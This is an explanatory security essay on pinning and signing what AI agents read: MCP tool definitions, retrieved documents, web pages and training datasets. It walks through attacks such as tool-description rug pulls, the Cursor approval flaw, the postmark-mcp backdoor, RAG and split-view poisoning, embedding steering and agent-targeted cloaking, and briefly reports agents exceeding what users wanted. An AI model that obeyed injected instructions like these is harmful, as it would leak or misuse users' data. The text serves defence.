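A signature check, like any identity pin, would let the browser run a malicious script if the host delivering it had signed it. Signatures would have suited polyfill.io's normal operation, because the service could have signed each script as it generated it. But they would have stopped the new owners only if the sellers had kept the private key. A server that signs scripts on demand also needs access to that key, so an intruder on the server could sign malicious ones. A publisher of finished releases can sign them on an offline machine instead.

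A thief who has only the key must still deliver a malicious script, for example by breaking into the CDN. WICG considers the damage limited because the site falls back to the protection it would have had without signatures. Replacing the key is harder because every site that pinned it has to edit its tags. If the courier changes keys before the firm has edited its tags, the firm's customers lose the map. A tag can list two keys, so the courier can announce a new key in advance and keep using the old one until those sites have added the new one.

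An attacker who controls the CDN doesn't always need the private key. If the courier signs all its scripts with one key, the attacker can send the firm's customers a different signed script in place of the map. In W3C TAG's *Signature-Based Integrity* (2025), W3C's technical reviewers postponed their verdict until the draft's editor had dealt with such substitutions. The draft's main answer is a separate key for each script, which means more keys to manage. The attacker could also send an old signed version with a known flaw.

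Martin Thomson, one of the reviewers, pointed out that signing can't show whether a visitor got the same application as everyone else. A dishonest publisher could still target selected phones, as polyfill.io's new owners did. In the same discussion, West mentioned a proposal from Meta and Mozilla that moves towards published lists of expected hashes, which would address this problem.

The draft accepts only Ed25519 signatures. Valsorda believes the December 2026 findings have broken or weakened that scheme. If so, browsers will need to support a different one, and every site that has pinned an Ed25519 key will have to replace it.

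## Does pinning a tool's definition stop later changes?

A tool definition seems well suited to a content pin because it is short enough for a person to read before approving it and normally changes only when its publisher revises it. Developers pin definitions mainly to stop rug pulls, changes that make a tool malicious after the user has approved it. The pin detects any change to the definition's text, though somebody still has to recognise the change as an attack. It does not detect an attack that changes only the program behind the text.

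### How an approved tool can change

A server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and an MCP client has no built-in way to detect the change, according to *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks. The model then treats the new description as trusted input when it plans.

A tool's description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool. The security company Trail of Bits calls this line jumping in *We built the security layer MCP always needed*. A description from one server enters the model's context and can steer how the model uses other servers' tools. A user who checks every call to the malicious tool may therefore never see one.

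NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide, describes a demonstration in which researchers at Invariant Labs connected an application to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and a malicious server. The malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description made the application expose the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server, without the user's knowledge or approval.

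MCP allows a server to change a tool's definition, and a malicious server can omit the change notice. To detect changes, a client therefore has to compare the definitions itself.

Two newer rules make the comparison easier. Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, a server must not vary its tool list between connections or as a side effect of other requests, and it should return the tools in the same order each time. Some honest servers did vary their lists. In the Cursor forum thread *MCP*, users described servers that show one tool at first and add the rest once the user or agent opts in. The list may still depend on the user's credentials, so two colleagues can correctly hold different pins for the same server.

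Tool definitions still have no field for a hash or a signature in the current draft on Model Context Protocol's website. There are proposals to add them:

- SEP-1766 would make servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note by developers of software that intercepts MCP traffic. The Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July doesn't include it.
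- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signatures that cover the whole definition. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a kind of document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Sharif revised it in August.

A hash that the server publishes would give clients a standard way to name the version they approved. It would not stop a rug pull by itself, because a malicious server can publish a new hash with the new text.

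### Cursor approved a name

An application can also record that the user approved something without recording what it was. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), written for the security company Check Point, reports that the code editor Cursor did this until July 2025. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Cursor reads a file in each project that lists the MCP servers the project uses. Each entry has a name, a command that Cursor runs on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Developers who work together often share this file along with their code, which made the following attack possible:

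1. Someone who can edit the shared project adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text.
2. A colleague opens the project. Cursor asks whether to allow the entry, and the colleague agrees.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name but changes its command to one that gives the attacker control of the colleague's computer.
4. The colleague updates the project or reopens Cursor. Cursor finds the name among the approved ones and runs the new command without asking.

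The command then ran each time the colleague opened the project. Cursor had stored the approval under the entry's name and never checked whether the contents had changed. An SSH client would have the same flaw if its known_hosts file listed server names without keys.

Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and the company released a fix on 29 July. The researchers' tests showed that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings the prompt back.

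The fix made the approval work like a content pin on the entry, but it doesn't cover the tools. If the entry's command fetches and runs the newest version of a package, the package can change while the entry stays the same, just as a version range lets npm install a new release. A remote server can also rewrite its tool definitions without changing the entry.

### Pinning the definition step by step

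To pin the tools themselves, a program has to stand between the server and the model. It can work like this:

1. It fetches the server's tool list and holds it back from the model.
2. It puts each definition *d* into a standard form *c*(*d*), for example by sorting the fields by name and removing the spaces between them. Two copies with the same content then have the same bytes.
3. It computes the hash *h* = H(*c*(*d*)).
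4. It looks for a stored hash under that server and tool. If it finds none, it shows the definition to the user and stores *h* if the user approves.
5. If the stored hash equals *h*, it passes the definition to the model.
6. If the hashes differ, it blocks the tool and asks the user to review the new definition. If the user approves, the new hash replaces the old one.

This is trust on first use with a review at first contact. Suppose the firm has approved the courier's delivery-booking tool, with the description "Books a delivery. Weight in kilograms." The approved definition has the hash *h₁*. The table shows three things the server might send later.

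| The server sends | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the same definition with its fields in another order | *h₁* | the model receives it |
| a new description, "Books a parcel delivery. Give the weight in kilograms." | *h₂* | the program blocks the tool and asks |
| the approved description plus a sentence telling the model to copy the firm's customer list into the delivery notes | *h₃* | the program blocks the tool and asks |

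A harmless rewording of a tool's definition and an attack produce the same warning. The hashes show neither the size of a change nor its danger, so someone has to read the text. If the program kept only the hash, that person can't see the old version, so the program should keep the approved text as well.

Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector is a wrapper that a user installs between an AI application and an MCP server without modifying either. When the user first adds a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and forwards none of their descriptions. The user reads the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and input descriptions in a separate program and confirms that they trust them. The wrapper then saves the approved configuration. If a tool later changes or a new one appears, the wrapper blocks that tool. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

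Blocking only a changed tool's calls would not stop line jumping, because the model would still read the new description. Trail of Bits also points out that a scanner run only at installation would miss poisoned text added in a later update.

A definition pin protects only the parts of the definition that the hash covers. If the hash covers only the main description, an attacker can put an instruction in the input format, which contains free text explaining each input. Definitions can also carry annotations about a tool's behaviour. According to the March post on the Model Context Protocol blog, clients must treat these as untrusted hints by default. Pinning a read-only annotation keeps the label in place but doesn't prevent the tool from writing.

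The program must also store the pin under an identifier that an impostor can't copy. The specification warns clients not to rely on the name a server reports for itself to tell servers apart, because two servers can have the same name.

None of this helps if the definition was hostile when the user approved it, because the hostile text will match the pin at every later check. Careful reading may not reveal the problem. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that a description can hide instructions in zero-width characters, which reviewers can't see but which still influence the model. Control codes can also hide text in a terminal window, and Trail of Bits' wrapper exposes them by turning them into visible letters.

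### Tests of poisoned tools

Several benchmarks have measured what happens when poisoned text reaches the model. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tried 17 types of attack on MCP applications from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, and more than 85% of the types succeeded on at least one of the three. A type counted even if it failed on the other two, so this figure doesn't measure the chance that a particular user would be harmed.

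*MCPTox* (2025) tested only poisoned tool descriptions. It ran 1,312 test cases on 20 models, using 353 tools from 45 real servers. In each case, a poisoned description contained instructions to misuse another, legitimate tool. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 72.8% of its cases. No model refused in more than 3% of cases, so attacks rarely failed because the model recognised and rejected them. These models are more than a year old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

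In these cases the description was poisoned from the start, which a definition pin wouldn't have prevented. But the results show the risk of passing a changed definition to the model without review, because the model receives the same kind of text either way.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) examined the checks that existing MCP applications make before they accept a tool, and concluded that those applications need further defences.

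### When only the code changes

In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had no connection with Postmark and had released 15 clean versions. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

The new line was in the code that sent the message. The tool's name, description and inputs could stay the same, so a pin on them would still have matched. A lockfile that listed version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code until somebody updated the lockfile.

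The postmark-mcp attack is one kind of rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP, gives five examples, and a definition pin works differently against each.

| What changes | What a definition pin does |
|---|---|
| The server replaces a reviewed description with a poisoned one | blocks the tool and asks |
| Calls start going to an attacker's server | nothing, if that server copies the definitions |
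| The publisher adds a backdoor to the code | nothing, if the definition stays the same |
| A package that the server depends on becomes malicious | nothing, if the definition stays the same |
| Many small edits gradually turn the tool into something else | asks at each edit, but the user sees only one small change at a time |

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, a directory from which applications find and install servers. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. The study doesn't show that any of these moves was an attack, and an honest publisher who changes hosting company leaves the same trace as an attacker. The protocol gave clients that had already installed a server no sign that it had moved.

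*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool's behavior instead of its definition. When the user admits a tool, the program sends it many valid inputs and records the replies, leaving out timestamps and other fields that always vary. Later it secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them again and compares the new replies with the recorded ones.

The chance of catching a change depends on how many inputs it affects. If a changed tool replies differently to a share *p* of the recorded inputs, the chance that a random sample of *m* of them shows no difference is about (1 − *p*)^*m*. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, the chance of missing it is 19% with 32 inputs and 4% with 64. In the researchers' tests, exact comparison on 64 inputs caught every replacement that differed on at least one recorded input. Two altered tools that differed only on inputs outside the recorded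 set always passed.

Chen and colleagues also built groups in which eight impostors copied a real tool's description but returned altered data. A program that chose by description picked the real tool about 11% of the time, the same as random choice among nine tools. Comparing replies found the real tool in 95.6% of cases. That rate would have been lower if the researchers had included tools whose impostors were all indistinguishable by their replies.

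In a further experiment, they replaced tools an agent was using but kept their descriptions. Bad data from the replacement tools reached 15 of 16 tasks. Checking the tools' replies first reduced this to 9. The agent completed as many tasks without the check as with it, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed the problem.

Real tools change their behaviour too. The researchers tested 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with the version numbers pinned. Seven tools changed their replies, three of them after the researchers had reinstalled the same versions. These changes show that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, though the researchers don't attribute them to attacks.

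Comparing replies would probably have missed postmark-mcp. The tool still sent the email, and it could return the same confirmation as before while sending a copy to the attacker. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect data theft that leaves the replies unchanged. Testing also means calling the tool, and a trial call to the courier's booking tool might book a real delivery.

### Honest updates and habitual approval

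Pinning a tool's definition means someone must decide whether to accept each change to its text, and honest publishers change it often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with several versions had changed what they advertised, and that 40.6% had done so while their identifiers stayed the same. The changes included rewritten descriptions and new addresses. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures cover only the servers' registry entries and don't measure how often a definition pin would raise a warning.

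They do give a rough idea of the workload. Kraishan compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from the 8,900 servers, or about four updates per server in a year or less. A firm connected to ten such servers would receive about 40 new versions in that time, though not all of them would change a tool definition. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, notes that nobody has yet measured how often live tools need rescanning.

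A change is a weak sign of danger, and a user can't infer from it alone that a server has turned hostile. In Kraishan's scan of server code, servers that had changed without a new identifier had almost three times the odds of a serious security weakness. But larger programs also had more weaknesses, and only 56% of the sample of findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real.

Trail of Bits warns that frequent updates will tire users, who may then miss an attack or stop using the wrapper. It gives no measurements, but there is some evidence from a related kind of prompt. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of requests for permission to act. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a user who always clicked "yes" would rarely notice any difference, and people learn to dismiss SSH warnings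 in the same way.

For servers that change often, Trail of Bits recommends that an organisation's security engineers review updates centrally. One trained person would then read each new definition once, and everyone else's agents could use the approved version. The work still grows with the number of updates, and a mistaken approval would affect the whole organisation.

Putting tool definitions into a standard form before comparing them removes some repeat approval prompts without weakening the check. Cursor asks for approval again after an added space. A program that ignored the order of fields and the spaces between them would not ask again over those differences, but it would have to keep spaces and invisible characters inside descriptions, because they could hide an instruction.

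### Letting a model review the changes

A language model could read each new definition, approve harmless rewordings and refer the rest to a person. Trail of Bits' wrapper takes a more cautious approach, letting the user run a separate detection system, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, while reviewing a change. Trail of Bits gives no figures for how often the system's results are correct.

Models may miss changes to a tool's definition. Metere cites tests in which a server offered a harmless tool, then changed its input rules before the model called it. Models instructed to be permissive never spotted the change. But they were doing other work at the time, and a model that only has to compare two versions should find the task easier.

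Anthropic's system for Claude Code has a model judge an agent's proposed actions in place of the user. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, and judging an action differs from judging a tool's description. A reviewer with that error rate could still considerably reduce the number of approval prompts, but it would let some attacks through.

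If the reviewing model mistakenly approves a poisoned definition, the program stores the new hash, and later checks pass. The reviewer has to read the attacker's text to judge it, so the attacker can write that text to influence the reviewer as well as the agent. It would be safer to let the model approve only edits that meet a fixed rule, such as changing only punctuation, and to send every added instruction or new input to a person.

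### Signing each version of a definition

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, or ETDI, adds a publisher's signature to definition pinning. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign every definition together with a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client then checks each definition it receives:

1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
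2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks.
3. If the version number is the same as the approved one, it compares the hashes. If they differ, it reports tampering and asks again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks for a new approval.
5. If the version is older, the client's own policy decides what happens.

The signature helps most at first contact. If the client already has the courier's real key, it can detect a stranger who copies the courier's description, because the stranger can't sign with that key. The client still asks about every new version, even a signed one, so the signature doesn't reduce the number of prompts. With an identity pin alone, a signed update would pass automatically.

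ETDI handles code changes less well than Bhatt and colleagues suggest. Their example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial information while keeping its old version number. If the publisher doesn't change the signed definition, the signature and the hash both remain valid. ETDI lets the publisher include a hash of the tool's API contract, which describes the requests the tool's program accepts and the replies it returns, but a program can follow that contract and still copy the user's files. The declared permissions would stop the wallpaper tool only if something on the user's computer enforced them.

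Signing also requires publishers to manage keys and application developers to change their software, while Trail of Bits' wrapper requires neither. Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype to show that the design is feasible, but they report no measurements of its security or of how users respond to the prompts.

### Checks at admission

Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission decides whether an application may use a server and which of the server's tools the agent may call. Metere has tested it more thoroughly than Bhatt and colleagues tested ETDI. It passed all 48 automated tests. In a larger trial, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list of permitted tools and 14,378 forged statements of a server's identity, and the program rejected them all.

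Those totals are less impressive than they look, because the program accepts a tool only if its name matches the list exactly, and the model had no private key to sign a forgery. A thousand attempts would have been nearly as informative. The smaller set of handmade attacks was more useful. Metere fixed a flaw they revealed in an earlier version, which didn't properly check which address a signed statement belonged to. In a test with Google's real Gmail server, the program allowed a listed tool and refused an unlisted one.

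Google doesn't publish the signed statement the design calls for, and Metere says public MCP servers generally don't either. For Gmail, the application relied on its own signed record of the server instead. The list of permitted tools gave most of the protection in that test.

The allowlist limits which tools the agent can call, but it doesn't pin their descriptions. The agent can't use a new tool that the courier's server adds, but if the server rewrites the description of a tool already on the allowlist, the name still matches and the call goes through. The model also still sees the server's own list of tools, so a poisoned description can influence it even when the allowlist forbids that tool. Metere states that the design doesn't cover changes after admission and leaves them to a separate program that monitors the definitions.

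| Scheme | What it checks | If only the definition changes | If only the code changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor since July 2025 | the entry that starts the server | no effect | no effect | Charikov and colleagues confirmed that edits to the entry bring a prompt |
| mcp-context-protector | instructions, descriptions and inputs | blocks until the user approves | no effect | working software, no measurements |
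| ETDI | the publisher's signature, version and definition | asks the user | no effect unless the signed contract changes | prototype, no measurements |
| Attested admission | the server's identity and tool names | no effect unless a name changes | no effect | its designer's own tests |
| ProbeID | a sample of the tool's replies | no effect | refuses the tool if the sampled replies differ enough | experiments, plus eleven weeks of observing 59 real tools |

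Metere suggests filing each definition pin under the server's verified identity and the tool's name. The identity check would stop an impostor from supplying the first copy, and the pin would catch the real server's later edits to the approved definition. Both checks would still pass if the courier's publisher added a line of code like the one in postmark-mcp. Restricting which servers the tool's program may connect to would not have stopped that line either, because the hidden copies went out through Postmark along with the original emails. A program that checked the recipients of each outgoing email would have been more likely to catch them.

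## Can retrieved documents be pinned by hash?

Retrieved documents can run to thousands of pages, and their owners mostly edit them with human readers in mind, whereas a tool definition is short and its publisher knows that agents read it. Whether hashing documents is practical depends largely on who holds the copy. Hashes work well for closed collections such as a company handbook or an archived set of papers, because the firm keeps the files and decides when they change. A hash of a whole web page will often fail on the next visit, because the page's owner can edit it at any time and send different text to different readers.

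Many agents read documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for passages related to a question and puts them in the model's context.

### From the file to the model's context

Suppose the firm gives its agent a staff handbook of 40 files. One of them contains the rule that drivers may leave a parcel with a neighbour only if the customer has agreed.

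1. The program fetches the files from the firm's shared drive.
2. It splits each file into passages of a few hundred words.
3. It indexes the passages. For each one it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and stores the two together.
4. When a driver asks about neighbours, it computes an embedding of the question and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest.
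5. It puts those passages in the model's context with the question.

The program can take hashes at several of these steps.

| What the program hashes | What the hash detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| each file, at step 1 | a changed file, the next time the program fetches it | edits to the stored passages |
| each passage, at step 2 | edits to the stored passage, if the program checks again at step 5 | a false embedding |
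| each passage with its embedding, at step 3 | later edits to either | an embedding that never matched the text |
| the list of approved files and their hashes | a file that someone adds or removes | anything bad in an approved file |

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an attacker who can't add documents but can rewrite passages between retrieval and the prompt, for example by breaking into a cache or editing the document store. The original files would be intact and their hashes would still match. To catch the edit, the program has to hash each passage again just before the model reads it.

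Embeddings need their own check. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines signed document packs for offline devices. These packs often include precomputed embeddings because computing them on a small device is slow. An attacker who controls the publishing process can ship harmless text with embeddings that rank the wrong passage first in retrieval. The signature is valid, and a reviewer who reads the text finds nothing wrong.

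The device could recompute the embeddings and compare them, but honest results differ slightly between machines, so comparing hashes would reject honest packs. Allowing a tolerance lets an attacker change which passage ranks first. Suppose the right passage's embedding lies at an angle of 40° from the question's and the nearest rival's at 42°, a margin of 2°. If the device accepts any embedding whose cosine similarity to its own result is at least *τ* = 0.999, the attacker can rotate the rival's embedding toward the question's by arccos 0.999, or about 2.6°. The rival then lies at 39.4° and ranks first. In general, the attacker can displace the right passage whenever the margin is smaller than arccos *τ*.

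Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that margins are usually small. A tolerance wide enough for the normal differences between full-precision and compressed runs of a small model left 98–100% of queries open to the attack. On a Raspberry Pi (a small computer) running its own language model, the attack cut correct answers from 75% to 39%. Their remedy is to round embeddings to coarse codes, which small differences seldom change, and have the device replace the shipped codes with its own. A firm with an ordinary computer can avoid the problem by computing all its embeddings from text it has checked.

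### Datasets that listed addresses

The best-known study of documents that change over time is about data used to train models. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M list web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make the images hard to distribute. Anyone who trains a model on such a dataset has to download the images again, perhaps years after the dataset's makers did.

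Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could replace some of the images in web-scale training datasets by buying domain names whose registrations had lapsed. They called this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its users see different content at the same address. In 2023, domains hosting 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 a year.

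To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains and logged requests, returning only "not found" errors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a local copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had actually carried out such an attack.

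The proposed defence is to pin every image by its hash. The dataset's makers record the hash when they collect the image, and users keep a download only if its hash matches. The makers have to do this at collection because some of the domains hosting the images expire before the dataset is published. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

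The check also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original hash, so the check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. The researchers found only one domain in the dataset where both the owner and the appearance of the images had changed, and it served advertisements. Most of the rejected images had probably only been resized or saved in another format.

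A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can exploit this tolerance, as with embeddings, by crafting a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

The makers of six of the datasets in the study have since published SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses, included a hash for each image to guard against poisoning. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose makers archived the images themselves, because other people can change what a web address returns. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with American, British and New Zealand agencies, advised dataset publishers to attach hashes and users to discard data that fails the check.

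Adoption is still uneven. Three large datasets that appeared after the study's first release had no hashes. Two older face datasets had them before the study, but nearly all the download scripts people wrote for those datasets ignored the hashes.

LAION's hashes later helped it remove suspected illegal material, a use nobody had planned. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. A hash check would have accepted these images because the dataset included their hashes. But LAION (2024) could also compare the hashes with lists from child protection organisations, and it removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead by then, without opening any. Anyone with an older copy of the dataset still had to compare it with the new release and delete the links that had been removed.

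### Text planted before the first hash

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its English articles twice a month, and model developers train on them. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the vandalised version permanently, and a hash of the snapshot would match that version.

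The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though editing limits and bans would lower the figure. They suggested delaying each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. Waiting periods for software packages work on the same principle.

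Attacks on retrieval collections also tend to rely on planting a document. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists entry points including Wikipedia edits, web pages, company wikis, shared documents and material imported from third parties. A handbook that every employee can edit is therefore more exposed than it looks. *TRIS* (2026) summarises PoisonedRAG, an attack in which each planted text has one part that gets it retrieved, for instance by repeating the expected question, and another that leads the model to the attacker's answer. With five such texts per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes CorruptRAG, which needs only one document that presents the true answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current.

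*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested planted documents against a list of hashes. The collection held the UK government's building guidance, and the list recorded the hash of each official file. The study used 150 questions, many about specific values such as the width of an escape stair, and planted up to five false passages for each. With five passages per question, 33 of the 150 answers (22%) gave the attacker's value.

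The success rate was lower partly because an answer that also contained the correct value didn't count as a success. The system retrieved the false text every time, even when there was only one passage, so retrieval didn't lower the rate. Under attack, the share of correct answers fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers in a strongly assertive tone fell by only 4.3 points, so users couldn't tell from the tone which answers were wrong.

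One defence dropped every retrieved passage whose document was not on the list. In the configuration that He used, this did not measurably reduce accuracy on the clean collection, though a variant reduced it by 32 points. Another defence checked answers against their cited sources. It stopped the attacks mainly by refusing to answer 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and it reduced accuracy on the clean collection by up to 74 points.

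The list did not keep out all unapproved text, because the system in the experiment also builds a graph of the things its documents mention, with short descriptions that don't record which document they came from. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, the filter withheld its passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text reached the model the same way. A firm should therefore apply its list before indexing, so that the program never builds anything from an unapproved file. This was a master's thesis on one system and one collection, so the percentages may not carry over, but the same problem could occur wherever a program stores summaries without recording their sources.

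For the firm's handbook, the hashes would work as follows.

| What happens | File hashes alone | File hashes plus a list of approved files |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the neighbour rule after approval | reject the edited file | reject the edited file |
| Someone adds a 41st file with a false "amendment" | no effect, since no pin exists for it | reject the new file |
| The false amendment was there when the manager approved the files | keep it | keep it |
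| The manager corrects the rule but forgets to update the pins | reject the correction | reject the correction |

### When the agent sees a different page

Even a careful reviewer may hash a different version of an open web page from the one the agent reads. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often sites treat agents differently from browsers. In October 2026 they visited 4,705 popular sites under the names of an ordinary browser and various AI agents, changing nothing else. When the program identified itself as ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of sites returned the same page they gave the browser, 5% returned an altered page and 21% refused the request.

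These rates already allow for pages that change on their own. Timestamps, rotating advertisements and personalisation alter the bytes of most pages between visits, so a reviewer's hash would often fail on the reviewer's own second visit. When Chen and colleagues compared only the main text without correcting for such changes, 7.2% of sites seemed to treat two identical browsers differently, almost as many as seemed to treat AI agents differently.

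Few sites served text meant only for agents. The study found four that addressed AI systems in passages missing from the browser's copy. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and a third added a preamble for AI readers to its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text, which it left out of the version served to people and Google's search crawler.

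The 21% figure may overstate how much the refusals affect the major companies' agents, because many sites refuse visitors that merely claim to be an AI company's agent. Anthropic's real page fetcher received 77% of 180 pages that sites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it. But the researchers could have missed pages that sites alter only for genuine agents.

Suppose the firm's manager opens the courier's rates page, which has a table of rates, a rotating advertisement and customer reviews. The manager could hash the whole page or only the table.

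| What the agent receives a week later | Hash of the whole page | Hash of the rates table |
|---|---|---|
| the same rates with a different advertisement | fails | matches |
| a notice refusing AI agents | fails | fails |
| the same rates, plus a paragraph for agents that recommends the dearest service | fails | matches |
| the same rates, plus a customer review that contains an instruction | fails | matches |
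| new rates | fails | fails |

The hash of the whole page fails every time, so the firm learns nothing from it. The hash of the table fails when the agent can't get the rates or the rates have changed, which is what the firm wants to know. But it protects the agent only if the program passes the table alone to the model. If the model also reads the rest of the page, it reads the paragraph for agents and the instruction in the review, even though the table passed its check.

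The firm could also save the copy that the agent fetched, have the manager read it, and let the agent use that copy from then on. The page then becomes part of a closed collection. Valsorda similarly told Go programmers to read the copy that their tools download. Chen and colleagues suggest that services that answer questions from the web should also fetch each page as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy.

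### Signatures and trusted publishers

With an identity pin, the firm's program would accept any rates sheet that the courier had signed, so the courier could change its rates without waiting for approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends something similar for training data, where the original is signed and whoever makes a revision signs that revision.

Content credentials apply the idea to photographs, video and other media. Each credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, bound to that file. According to the agencies' guidance, credentials alone aren't enough to determine whether the content is true. For example, a photograph of a damaged parcel can have a complete and genuine history but a caption that blames the wrong courier.

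Most agents have only a weaker kind of identity pin, a list of trusted domains. A site's certificate shows that the agent reached the right domain, but not who wrote the text on the page or whether the domain has changed hands, as polyfill.io did. The news publisher that served sponsored text to agents would have passed this check because the text came from its own site.

A trusted site can carry text from anyone in its comments, reviews and wiki pages. If the courier's server automatically signs each whole page, the signature also covers any hostile customer review on it. The signature is correct, since the courier did publish the review, but the firm trusted the courier's key only for the courier's own statements. To avoid this, the courier could sign the rates table separately and the firm could pass only signed text to the agent.

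A publisher can also divide authority among several keys. In the signed packs that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied, one key is enough to add a passage, but changing an existing one takes signatures from several editors. Someone who stole the key for additions could plant new text but not change existing passages. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's earlier work showed the limit of this design when a poisoned pack with valid signatures passed every check.

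### Old text under a valid pin

A pinned document can do harm by going out of date, even if no one tampers with it. If the courier raises its price for a 10-kilogram parcel from £7.20 to £8.10 and the agent keeps quoting from the pinned list, the firm loses 90p on each parcel. If the courier's safety notice used to allow damaged batteries in a sealed box but now bans them, an agent relying on the pinned notice may send out something that can catch fire.

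How often the agent works from an old copy depends on how often somebody checks the source. If a document changes at random, on average every *T* days, and the firm checks it every *R* days, the copy is out of date for a share of the time equal to

1 − (1 − e^(−*R*/*T*)) / (*R*/*T*).

If a price list changes every 90 days on average, a pinned copy is out of date about 15% of the time with monthly checks and about 0.6% of the time with daily checks. A program can fetch the page and compare hashes every day with very little computation, but a person still has to read what changed.

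The agent can't avoid the problem by believing whichever text is presented as newer, because attackers present their text that way too. CorruptRAG relies on this, and so did one of He's attacks, which planted a fake booklet of amendments to the building rules. The system repeated the false amendment notices in all 18 of its answers on the subject. Genuine amendments can look much like fake ones. On two questions about which official document a value came from, the system never named the one in force.

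He recommends that organisations admit every document, including official amendments, through a logged process that verifies where it came from. Answers should state the edition and start date they rely on, and people should check any value that affects safety. In the pin, the firm can store the document's edition, the date it took effect and the date by which somebody must review it again, alongside the hash.

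When the source no longer matches the pin, the agent's response should depend on how much harm an error could do. For the price list, the agent can keep quoting the pinned rates with their date until the manager reads the new ones. For the safety notice, it should stop arranging battery shipments and ask, because the new version may be forged and the old one may no longer be safe to follow.

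## Can tool outputs be pinned?

A pinned price list stays useful until the courier changes its rates, which may not happen for months. Most tool outputs go out of date much sooner. If the firm's agent checks its inbox at nine and again at ten, one new message changes the hash, and a match would show only that nothing had arrived. Search results and bank balances should also change, so an agent that pinned Monday's balance would reject a correct new balance on Tuesday.

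A program can still pin other things about a live output, such as the server that sends it, the program that computes it and its format. It can also keep a signed record of which reply answered which request. A reply that carries an injection can pass all of these checks, so the agent also needs limits on what a reply can make it do.

### Outputs that can be hashed

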